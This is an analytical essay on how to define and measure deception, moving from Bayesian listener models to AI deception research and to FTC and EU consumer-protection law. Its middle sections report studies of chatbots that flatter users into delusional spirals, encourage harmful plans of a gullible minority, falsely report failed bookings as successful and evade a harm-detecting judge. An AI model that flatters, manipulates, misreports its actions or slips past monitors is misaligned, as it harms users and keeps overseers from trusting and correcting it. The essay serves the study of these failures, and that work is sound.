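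For credulous listeners, though, the speaker can make a meaningful promise and keep it. A true message never lowers the probability such a listener gives the true state, and a lie reduces it to zero. Suppose we use her prior as the baseline and look only at the probability of the truth. Then a speaker whose messages all have accepted meanings passes for every credulous listener whose prior gives the truth some probability exactly when he never lies. If the baseline is instead the best alternative message, he must tell the whole truth to pass.

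This promise still allows Mary's answer about Valentino's illness. Taken literally, her answer raises the probability of the actual state, in which he has been ill and she has seen him. But it lowers the overall probability that she has seen him, which is what John asked about.

### Listeners whose prior excludes the truth

If a listener gives the true state a prior of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero after every message she considers possible. The theorem then reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Nobody can deceive her about that state under the prior baseline, because her belief in it can't fall below zero, but nobody can inform her of it either. If she hears a message that she considered impossible in every state, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and doesn't determine her belief.

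A very small prior causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a listener gives the truth one chance in a million and hears independent reports that are each right 90% of the time. Each correct report multiplies her odds by 9, so six in a row raise her probability for the truth to about 35%, and a seventh raises it to about 83%.

A Bayesian listener believes the chance that her probability for any given state will grow to k times its prior is at most 1/k. Statisticians call one result of this *false confidence*. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) explains that the inequality is reassuring for a Bayesian who believes her prior but a problem for one who doesn't. In the paper's example, a vague prior gives a collision a small probability, so the posterior is unlikely to become large even when the collision is imminent.

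### Listeners who slightly misjudge the speaker

Suppose next that the listener has roughly the right idea of how the speaker behaves. She assumes a rule σ′ in which the probability of each message in each state is within a factor of exp(δ) of the true one:

exp(−δ) σ(m | θ) ≤ σ′(m | θ) ≤ exp(δ) σ(m | θ).

Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds between two states by a ratio of two such probabilities. The numerator can be off by a factor of exp(δ) in one direction and the denominator by the same factor in the other, so her posterior odds differ from the correct ones by a factor of at most

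exp(2δ).

For δ = 0.1 this is about 1.22. After message B, the buyer's probability of a leak would be between 0.29 and 0.38 instead of exactly 1/3. A weaker form of the average-accuracy theorem also holds. Her average probability for the truth is at least exp(−2δ) times her prior, or about 0.41 for δ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5. This holds for every speaker and every listener who misjudges him by no more than δ.

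The errors can multiply over a conversation. After ten messages with δ = 0.1 for each, a listener's odds may be off by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so she could assign a probability of 0.88 where she should assign 0.5. The bound also holds only if she allows for everything the speaker might do. A credulous buyer assigns zero probability to the seller saying "the roof is sound" when the roof leaks. If the seller sometimes does say it then, no δ is large enough to include her.

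### Chatbots that agree with the user

Recent work on chatbots shows what happens when a listener gets the speaker's rule wrong many times in a row. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its users and validate their opinions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who went through delusional spirals and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user.

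*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who wants to know whether a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one. With probability π it reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it must invent it. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.

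The naive user updates by Bayes' rule but assumes that π is zero, so she violates only the assumption that the listener knows the speaker's true rule. Each report multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 1.5, and she becomes 99% confident in a side once it has twelve more reports than the other. When π is 1, the reports carry no information, so the correct factor is 1.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. These spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and happened in half of conversations at π = 1. A chatbot that could select facts but not invent them caused fewer spirals than one that could invent them, but still more than an impartial one.

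A user who knew π exactly would be much safer. The probability this user assigns to the truth starts at 0.5 and would have to fall to 0.01, a fiftieth of its prior value. If we treat the conversation up to that point as a single message, then by the earlier bound, this happens at most 2% of the time, whatever the chatbot's strategy.

The paper's "informed" user comes close to this. She understands both strategies and infers π during the conversation, initially treating all values as equally likely. The 2% limit then applies to the average over those values, though not to each one. In the simulations, she spiraled far less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she could tell that the chatbot was flattering her. Flattery that used only true facts was harder for her to detect and worked better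 on her than flattery that used invented ones. So the spiraling of the title's "ideal Bayesians" doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows occasional disasters and doesn't apply to the naive user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) drops the same assumption in a different model. The user picks a hypothesis according to her current belief, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. She mistakes them for examples from the real world. On average, her belief in each hypothesis does not change, because the evidence comes from her own expectations and not from the truth. But as the chatbot keeps supplying examples of one hypothesis, she grows more certain of it.

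They also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule governing triples of numbers such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people whose chatbot showed them triples from a random list, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker. Participants found the rule less often with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

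### A promise that covers every preference

A speaker who can't account for every way listeners form beliefs may still be able to account for every goal they might have. Sobel fixes the belief rule µ and asks which messages harm a listener who chooses the best action given her beliefs.

His Proposition 6 concerns listeners who gain only by matching their action to the state. The doctor's patients would be such listeners if a cyst, an infection and a tumour each needed a different treatment and the wrong treatment did no good. If a message is deceptive, some other message would serve every such listener at least as well, leaving ties aside. If it isn't deceptive, it is better than any alternative for at least one such listener.

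Proposition 7 allows the listener any preferences but requires strong deception, in which another message would have moved the listener's belief straight toward the truth. A strongly deceptive message harms every listener who would have acted differently after the better message. Conversely, a message that is harmful whatever the listener's preferences must be strongly deceptive.

With two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive, so the result covers all buyers in the roof example. After B, the probability of a leak is 1/3. A cautious buyer who refuses any house with a leak probability above 0.2 walks away, as she would have done after A, and loses nothing. A buyer who accepts any leak probability below 0.5 buys the leaking house. No buyer does better after B than after A, whatever she wants from a house, much as "for every f" in the definition of semantic security covers every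 question the adversary might ask.

Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, use the same kind of guarantee for a different purpose. An investor acts on a hidden tip, and the sender wants her to be able to explain any trade using public information alone. He doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take, so the definition requires an explanation to exist for every utility function in a class. But she always knows the sending rule and uses Bayes' rule to form her beliefs.

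Sobel's propositions also hold µ fixed. Even if Rosa and Carl both want only a dry house, the seller's words will still shift their beliefs in opposite directions.

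## Restricting the claim to a modelled listener

Sobel's propositions hold for any belief rule µ, but applying them requires choosing one. Researchers who want to measure a language model's deceptiveness, or train it to deceive less, therefore specify a particular listener and work out what she would believe. They can then claim only that the model does not deceive a listener of this kind, and the value of that claim depends on how closely she resembles the people who use the system.

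### A buyer who believes most of what she hears

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which one language model tries to persuade another. In one of its four tasks, a seller wants a buyer to come and see a house. The house may or may not have each of five features: a large size, a garage, a basement, a backyard and a quiet neighbourhood. The seller can tell the truth about each feature, lie about it or leave it out.

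The buyer updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how the seller talks:

b′(s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × b(s).

Here b(s) is her belief in state s before message a, and b′(s) is her belief afterwards. π̂(a | s) is the probability she thinks the seller would send a in that state, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1. Her π̂ need not match the seller's real rule. Abdulhai and colleagues give her a naive π̂, under which any feature the seller states is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, a buyer who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9 on hearing that there is a garage, much as Rosa would. If ε is 0, she is the credulous listener. If ε is positive, a lie never makes her rule out the truth completely, so later messages can still correct her.

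The measure of deception, which they call belief misalignment, is

(1/n) × ( ‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖ ).

The list φ records which features are present, as ones and zeros. The lists b₀ and bₙ hold the buyer's beliefs about those features before the first and after the last of the seller's n messages. The double bars mean adding up the gaps feature by feature. The score is positive if she ends up further from the truth than she was before the conversation, and a lie that the seller corrects before the end adds nothing to it.

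In one sample conversation, the buyer starts by believing that the house has all five features, but it has no garage and no basement. The seller answers her questions truthfully, and after three messages she has no errors left. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An older measure adds up how far her beliefs moved in any direction. It gives this honest seller a 2, and scores in this task generally run from 0 to 2.5.

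The beliefs in these scores come from a separate language model, not from the formula for the buyer. The model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes, and its estimates can be odd. In an example from another task, a charity worker never lies to a donor but avoids mentioning that the charity lacks a dedicated team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. A count of deceptive statements gives zero, while belief misalignment gives 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues present as a success for their measure. But according to the beliefs they list, the donor was already wrong on both points before the worker said anything. The score rose because of two new errors. One was the belief that the charity's next project was not a community kitchen in Kenya, although the worker had talked about the kitchen in nearly every answer. This error looks more like a mistake by the estimating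 model than an effect of the omissions.

Belief misalignment agrees fairly well with human judgment. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, and belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the older measure of belief change and 0.672 for the count of deceptive statements. With only 60 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over the older measure could be chance. The raters were judging how deceptive a conversation looked to someone reading it, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a real buyer or donor would have ended up with the beliefs the model estimated.

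### Training a speaker against the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that receive a higher reward. They rewarded the model for low belief misalignment.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
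| Llama 3-70B-Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Their model after fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Their best model after reinforcement learning | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the reported 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage is hard to interpret because a score of zero does not mean "no deception". The original scores can be negative, and the table rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling spreads the whole possible range evenly, a conversation that leaves the buyer's accuracy unchanged scores 0.5, so the seller with 0.49 was doing about as much good as harm. The trained seller clearly leaves the modelled buyer better informed.

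The task reward also fell by about a quarter, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider a significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations removed less of the misalignment but barely reduced the reward. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. The larger Llama model scored worse with that instruction (0.75) than without it (0.67).

Because the same measure supplied both the reward and the final score, the experiment shows that training can produce a speaker who rarely misleads this listener, but not how that speaker would do with a different one. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates deception if the listener overreacts to minor cues, and understates it if she resists changing her mind. They reply that the listener in their setup is rational. A developer who relies on the measure must assume that the system's users are rational in the same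 way.

### Reading beliefs off behaviour

One can also define a listener's belief without assigning her any probabilities. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception within structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the events and decisions in a game affect one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and illustrates it with a war game.

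A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and would get only 1 by retreating.

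The definition has three parts:

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. Had the outcome been guaranteed anyway, the agent would have been willing to switch.
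- A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller does not believe it.

By this definition, a weak signaller that defends deceives the target about its strength. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to make the target hold back, since a weak signaller would rather retreat and get 3 points if the target were never going to attack.

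If the baseline is instead the prior, defending is not deceptive. Both types always defend, so defending carries no information, and a Bayesian target gives "strong" a probability of 0.9 before and after seeing it. Ward's definition compares the signaller's policy with an honest one under which weak signallers retreat. It therefore agrees with Sobel's definition, under which defending is deceptive because retreating would have revealed the truth.

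One can test for beliefs of this kind by changing what an agent observes and watching what it does, which is convenient when the agent is a computer program. But under this test, what a listener believes depends partly on her goals. When Sobel's half-lying seller says that a leaking roof is sound, a bold buyer and a cautious buyer both think there is a 1/3 probability of a leak. The bold buyer buys the house, acting as though the roof were sound, so she has a false belief. The cautious buyer walks away, as she would if she knew the roof leaked, so she has no false belief. A third buyer, who wants the house whatever its condition, has no belief about the roof, so nobody can deceive her about it, even if she later has to pay for repairs.

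Sahbane and colleagues built two training methods on the definition. The first removes the signaller's influence on the target during training, so that the signaller has nothing to gain from misleading it. This produces an honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the signaller earns points by helping the target bet on the correct number out of three, but occasionally gains more if the target bets on a wrong one. The method fails there because a signaller without any influence cannot score and so learns nothing.

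The second method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. It adopts a better-scoring policy only after checking every possible setting of the game and finding no deception. The second game has just six settings, since there are three possible numbers and a motive to mislead is either present or absent. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games.

The check covers every setting, but only one listener, whose strategy is fixed. Sahbane and colleagues also point out that their games last one step, that checking every setting may be infeasible in larger problems, and that someone must supply the safe policy in advance. This last requirement resembles the problem of choosing the reference speaker H. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses Ward's definition more loosely, citing it in support of a working notion that keeps the misrepresentation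 and its effect on the recipient's behaviour but leaves out intention.

### Whose model of the listener counts

A speaker, a developer and an outside auditor may each have a different listener in mind. Suppose a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, but the house is small and has few bedrooms. The developer's listener treats the features of a house as unrelated, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments. The auditor's listener knows that 90% of houses with many bathrooms have many bedrooms, compared with 10% of other houses, and that the same percentages hold for being big. Both listeners initially give each feature a probability of 0.5, and after hearing the seller they give "many bathrooms" a probability of 0.95.

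| | Many bathrooms (true) | Many bedrooms (false) | Big (false) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either listener, before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Developer's listener, after | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Auditor's listener, after | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.77 |

The statement counts as non-deceptive under the developer's model of the listener but deceptive under the auditor's, although neither listener has reasoned badly. The example extends one in the appendix to Abdulhai and colleagues' paper, which also gives the opposite case. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who lies that it is big may make the buyer's belief about the bedrooms more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections between features out of their experiments because human raters would have found it hard to judge deception reliably.

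The speaker's own model of the listener is the natural one to use when deciding whether to blame him. A seller who never imagined that anyone would draw conclusions about the bedrooms from a statement about the bathrooms has at most been thoughtless. But a guarantee based on that model is easier to meet the less the speaker understands his listeners, because a speaker who understands them poorly can sincerely expect almost any statement to inform them.

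A developer can choose a model of the listener before release and train the system on it, but training then rewards any deception that the modelled listener fails to notice. An auditor who uses a different listener model can catch some of this deception, provided the developer hasn't trained on that model too. But the auditor's model is also an estimate of how users respond, and their actual responses are what matter to them.

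Some definitions leave the choice of listener model open. The survey *AI Deception* requires the receiver's action to be rational given her belief "under some bounded rationality or decision model". It also compares her belief with the system's belief instead of with the facts, so a mistaken system could deceive someone into believing the truth.

### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Relying on a model of a typical listener is especially risky when the speaker can tell its listeners apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot. They retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model.

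In one setting, the chatbot acts as a therapist and the user describes an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. The background descriptions of "gameable" users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The descriptions of the other users implied that they made their own decisions, and the simulation generated their ratings differently.

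Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller fractions, and it did not depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Mixing safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

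An auditor who poses as randomly chosen users could also easily miss the behaviour. If 2% of users trigger it, the chance that 50 conversations include none of those users is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The auditor would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

These results come from simulated users, and in the therapy setting the chatbot gave harmful encouragement more than it created false beliefs. The clearest deception came in a ticket-booking setting, where the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed without their seeing it. All the users in that setting were susceptible to this kind of deception, so the chatbot was not singling anyone out. The claim that a chatbot would lie selectively to a susceptible minority is therefore an inference from two separate findings, though not a large one. Williams and colleagues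 also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks.

The booking experiment also shows what can happen when developers train against a modelled judge. Williams and colleagues removed conversations from the training data if a second language model classified them as harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge detected less reliably. For example, the chatbot asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

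Sobel showed that a speaker who knows his listener's belief rule can always avoid deceiving her, but he can use the same knowledge to deceive her more effectively. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. It has much more information about users, who tell it about themselves.

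### The average listener, most listeners or the worst listener

For a listener L, let d(L) be how much further from the truth she is after the conversation than before it, so that a negative number means she is better informed. A developer could promise any of three things:

- the average of d(L) over all users is at most δ,
- the fraction of users with d(L) > δ is at most α, or
- d(L) ≤ δ for every L in a stated set C.

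Suppose one speaker adapts to its listeners. It improves the accuracy of 98% of them by 0.30 and worsens the accuracy of the other 2%, who are gullible, by 0.60. Another speaker says the same thing to everyone and improves everyone's accuracy by 0.20. If δ is zero, a promise is about whether people end up worse informed.

| Promise | Adaptive speaker | Uniform speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Average d(L) is at most zero | Passes (−0.28) | Passes (−0.20) |
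| At most 5% of users are worse informed | Passes | Passes |
| At most 1% of users are worse informed | Fails | Passes |
| Nobody in C is worse informed, and C leaves out gullible users | Passes | Passes |
| Nobody in C is worse informed, and C includes gullible users | Fails | Passes |

The adaptive speaker has higher average accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two on that measure, or trained for it, would end up with the one that misleads gullible users every time.

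Averaging only the harm, with people who end up better informed counted as zero, prevents gains for some users from offsetting losses for others. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm is h, at most a fraction h/t of users suffer harm of t or more. The adaptive speaker's average harm is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012. If the developer promised an average harm of at most 0.001, no more than one user in 600 could suffer harm of 0.60 or more.

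Limiting the fraction of misled users has a similar effect, but it doesn't control which users are misled. A 5% limit could allow occasional mistakes spread over everyone, or it could allow the same gullible people to be misled in every conversation. A developer could apply the limit to each group of users separately, but would have to know in advance which groups to check.

The promise about every listener in a set C is closest in form to semantic security. It holds for any mix of listeners drawn from C, so the developer doesn't need to know how common each kind is. But each listener added to C may further restrict what the speaker can say. If C includes both Rosa and Carl and the baseline is the prior, the speaker can pass only by staying silent.

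The set has to leave out Carl, but it can still include vulnerable people. Rosa and Carl cause trouble because they need opposite messages, whereas a gullible user who believes what she hears is well served by the same honest answer as everyone else. A promise that covers both gullible and careful listeners is demanding for a speaker who profits from gullibility, but it doesn't force him to be silent.

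The highest d(L) is harder to measure than the average. If a developer estimates d(L) for hundreds of modelled listeners, random errors tend to cancel in the average, but the listener with the highest score may just be the one with the largest error. Someone therefore has to examine the worst cases individually, as the charity example suggests.

### Defining deception by the speaker's aim

One way to avoid choosing a listener is to define deception by what the speaker is trying to do. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This adapts a definition from psychology under which the attempt need not succeed. Under this approach, a seller who tries to hide a leak deceives whether he is talking to Rosa or to Carl.

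This approach also separates deception from error. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026 draft) argues that purely behavioural definitions, including Tarsney's, do not consistently separate the two. In one of its cases, a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, although none does. When a user asks about it, the model says that it exists and links to a forum post, which convinces her. Tarsney's definition counts this as deceptive, because the statement keeps her from the belief she would endorse after seeing the evidence. Thormann thinks it is a mistake rather than strategic deception, because the model answered in line with its own representation of the facts.

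Thormann's alternative replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states that he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These are internal states that together function to produce suitable behaviour, so that the system tends to bring about what it g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be able to combine in different ways to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it acts on both a measured temperature and an adjustable target. A system strategically deceives someone if

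- its behaviour causes her to believe something false,
- it g-believes that this is false,
- it g-desires that she believe it,
- it g-believes that the behaviour will make her believe it, and
- the behaviour results from these states in the way they function to produce behaviour.

This definition still depends on a particular listener. The first condition requires her to end up with a false belief, though Thormann allows one to speak of attempted deception when she doesn't. The fourth requires the system to represent how she will respond. The definition therefore relies on the speaker's model of the listener, as Sobel's does, and it can't count a speaker as deceiving someone whose reaction he didn't foresee.

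Researchers don't yet know whether they can find such states in a real system. Thormann reviews studies in which researchers train simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity. Some classifiers can detect whether a statement is true, and others can detect what a character in a story believes. In another experiment, researchers replaced the activity that accompanies a prompt to lie with the activity from an honest prompt, which made the model answer honestly. Thormann concedes that these findings don't yet show that a model's representation of its listener's beliefs causes it to mislead her. He suggests testing this by disrupting the representation and seeing whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

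Because of such doubts, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* leaves out intention, following research on animal behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to show that deception explains why a model chose a particular output.

Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy chatbots reason in private before answering. In this reasoning, the chatbot often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but it almost always justified this by appealing to their well-being. The researchers hesitate to treat the reasoning as evidence of intent, because earlier research found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

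Thormann's distinction is also hard to apply to this chatbot. He excludes conditioned responses, such as an opossum playing dead whenever it is frightened, but says that false or flattering answers could count as strategic deception if the system adjusted them flexibly to what its listener was disposed to believe. The chatbot treated gullible users differently. That could be because it represented how they would react, or because training had conditioned it to respond that way to certain descriptions of users. The harm to users would be the same either way, so there is good reason to keep a behavioural measure even if one accepts Thormann's account of deception.

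### What "knowingly" leaves out

Byrnes's definition covers only systems that knowingly give false or misleading information, and definitions based on the speaker's aim have a similar condition. This condition excludes honest mistakes, but it can also exclude false claims by a speaker who has deliberately avoided finding out the truth. A seller who suspects that his roof leaks might avoid having it inspected so that he can keep calling it sound. He doesn't know that his claim is false, and may not even believe that it is.

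Training could produce the same result in a language model without anybody planning it. Thormann mentions that a model trained to please its users could benefit from the false g-belief that every user's idea is brilliant. It would then flatter people sincerely, so it would not strategically deceive them. Williams and colleagues observed something similar when their chatbot, in its private reasoning, misread a user's situation in a way that justified the answer training had rewarded. If developers penalised a model only for saying what it represents as false, it could avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by coming to represent convenient falsehoods as true.

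One response is to hold speakers responsible for what they could easily have found out as well as for what they know. The seller would then be responsible for avoiding the inspection, and a developer for a false belief that a simple test would have revealed. But someone then has to decide how much checking a speaker can reasonably be expected to do, much as someone has to decide which listeners belong in the set.

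## Restricting the claim to a reasonable listener in law

Legislatures have long prohibited misleading advertising, so courts and regulators have had to decide which listeners count. Some people will misunderstand an advertisement however carefully the seller words it, and American courts once came close to holding sellers responsible for all such misunderstandings. American and European law now use a reasonable listener instead, though the word "reasonable" leaves a good deal open. Sobel remarks that a reasonable receiver could be credulous or fully rational.

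### The ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), a case about encyclopedia sales, the U.S. Supreme Court held that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of people they do business with, and that laws protect the trusting as well as the suspicious.

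In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took this idea further. The company sold about $1 million of Rejuvenescence Cream, a foundation for make-up, between 1934 and 1939. It advertised "a vital organic ingredient" and promised skin with the texture of youth. Two medical experts told the FTC that nothing known to medicine could rejuvenate skin. The company offered no contrary evidence and refused to reveal its formula. It argued that nobody was deceived, because no straight-thinking person could believe such a claim.

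The court rejected this argument and held, quoting an earlier case, that the law protects the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC did not have to find a deceived customer, because a "capacity to deceive" was enough. It could also require advertisements to be so clear that, in a phrase from Isaiah, even fools would not go wrong.

Taken literally, this comes close to requiring that a speaker deceive no listener at all, which no useful speaker can promise. But the cream's advertisements were false, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a true advertisement that a foolish reader misreads.

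### Danish pastry and the reasonable consumer

The FTC retreated from this position in *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963). Kirchner sold Swim-Ezy, a swimming aid worn under a bathing suit, and advertised it as invisible. The FTC thought it unlikely that many buyers would take the word literally, although it ordered him to stop making other claims. It reasoned that an advertiser can't be liable for every misconception, "however outlandish". A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but American bakers don't deceive anyone by using the name. The FTC observed that even "a scrupulously honest claim" may mislead some people. The contrarian listener creates the same difficulty for a definition that covers everyone.

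The FTC (1983) quoted this passage in a policy statement that it sent to Congress as a letter, with two of its commissioners dissenting. Under the statement, the FTC finds deception when three conditions hold:

- there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer,
- the consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
- the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

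The FTC (2016) restated the same test when it addressed deceptively formatted advertising. The test doesn't require that the seller intended to mislead, or that anyone was misled.

A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it. The 1983 statement counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. We can therefore paraphrase his duty as a claim with its own "for every":

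for every reasonable reading r of the message, r is true on all material points.

A speaker can usually satisfy this restricted definition and still be useful. When the seller of a leaking house says "the roof leaks", Carl concludes that the roof is sound, but an ordinary buyer couldn't reasonably read it that way, so his reading doesn't count. "The committee tabled the proposal" has two reasonable readings for a mixed British and American audience, so the speaker would have to choose another verb.

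The FTC also presumes a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. A seller who hopes a few people will believe an absurd claim therefore can't easily defend himself by pointing out that it was absurd. Evidence of intention can decide which readings count, even though intention isn't part of the definition.

The statement also answers the earlier question about the baseline. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive if it leaves uncorrected a false expectation that consumers have reasonably formed from the seller's claims or the way he sells the product. Leaving out information that would have helped consumers isn't always deceptive. For example, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. The FTC held that his silence could mislead buyers, because at that price some would assume that no previous use had greatly reduced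 the car's value.

This is less demanding than Sobel's baseline, which compares a message with the most informative alternative. A seller need not tell the buyer everything, but he must correct false expectations his conduct creates. It also avoids Sobel's objection to using the buyer's prior belief, because a seller is not legally responsible for a mistake he did nothing to encourage.

### The same cream under the 1944 and 1983 standards

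The 1944 court considered whether the name "Rejuvenescence" represented that the cream would restore youth. It found that meaning in the dictionary, and a dermatologist testified that his patients understood the word the same way. He added that the average woman, who had heard so much about vitamins and hormones, might take the cream for a modern miracle. The court accepted that "the wise and the worldly" might know better, but held that the FTC could protect everyone else. It decided the case on the grounds that the claim was false and had the capacity to deceive.

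Under the 1983 statement, the FTC would first consider the advertisements as a whole to identify the representation. The name, the organic ingredient and the promises about skin together suggest that the cream changes the skin itself. The experts' evidence shows that it does not.

The FTC would then ask how a reasonable consumer would understand the advertisements, so the company's argument that nobody sensible would believe them becomes relevant. The company could say that "Rejuvenescence" is puffery, an obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or that buyers understood only that they would look younger while wearing make-up. But the FTC has rejected a similar defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". It concluded that the phrase, alongside that company's other gross exaggerations, would make consumers more willing to believe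 that the antenna was better than other kinds. The name "Rejuvenescence", next to the talk of ingredients, would probably make the promises about skin more believable in the same way. Even if most buyers expected nothing more than make-up, the false reading would still count if a significant minority of reasonable buyers shared it.

Finally, the FTC would ask whether the claim was material. It presumes that all express claims are material, and that most claims about what a product is for and how well it works are too.

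| Question | 1944 standard | 1983 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counts? | The public, including the credulous | Consumers acting reasonably, or reasonable members of a targeted group |
| Does it help to argue that no sensible person would believe the claim? | No | Yes, if the evidence supports it |
| Must the claim matter to buyers? | The court did not examine this separately | Yes, though the FTC would presume it here |
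| Is the claim deceptive? | Yes | Very probably |

The result is probably the same because the company made a serious claim that many ordinary people might believe. If it had instead put the name on plain face powder and promised nothing else, the 1944 standard could still support a ban, since the word has a plain meaning and someone might take it literally. Under the 1983 standard, the company would have a real chance of showing that reasonable buyers treated the name as a boast.

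### The average consumer in European law

European law developed its version of the reasonable listener in a case about egg labels. A German company, Gut Springenheide, sold packs labelled "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and put a slip in each one praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. A German appeal court found that the label and the slip would mislead a significant proportion of consumers into thinking that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities.

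A national court asked the EU's highest court whether it should find out what consumers actually expected or apply a legal idea of a purchaser. If actual expectations mattered, it also asked whether to consider the informed average consumer or the casual one, and what percentage of consumers would be enough. The Court of Justice (1998) replied that national courts must consider what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would presumably expect from the label. Courts should generally be able to judge this themselves, but may order a survey or an expert's report if they have particular difficulty.

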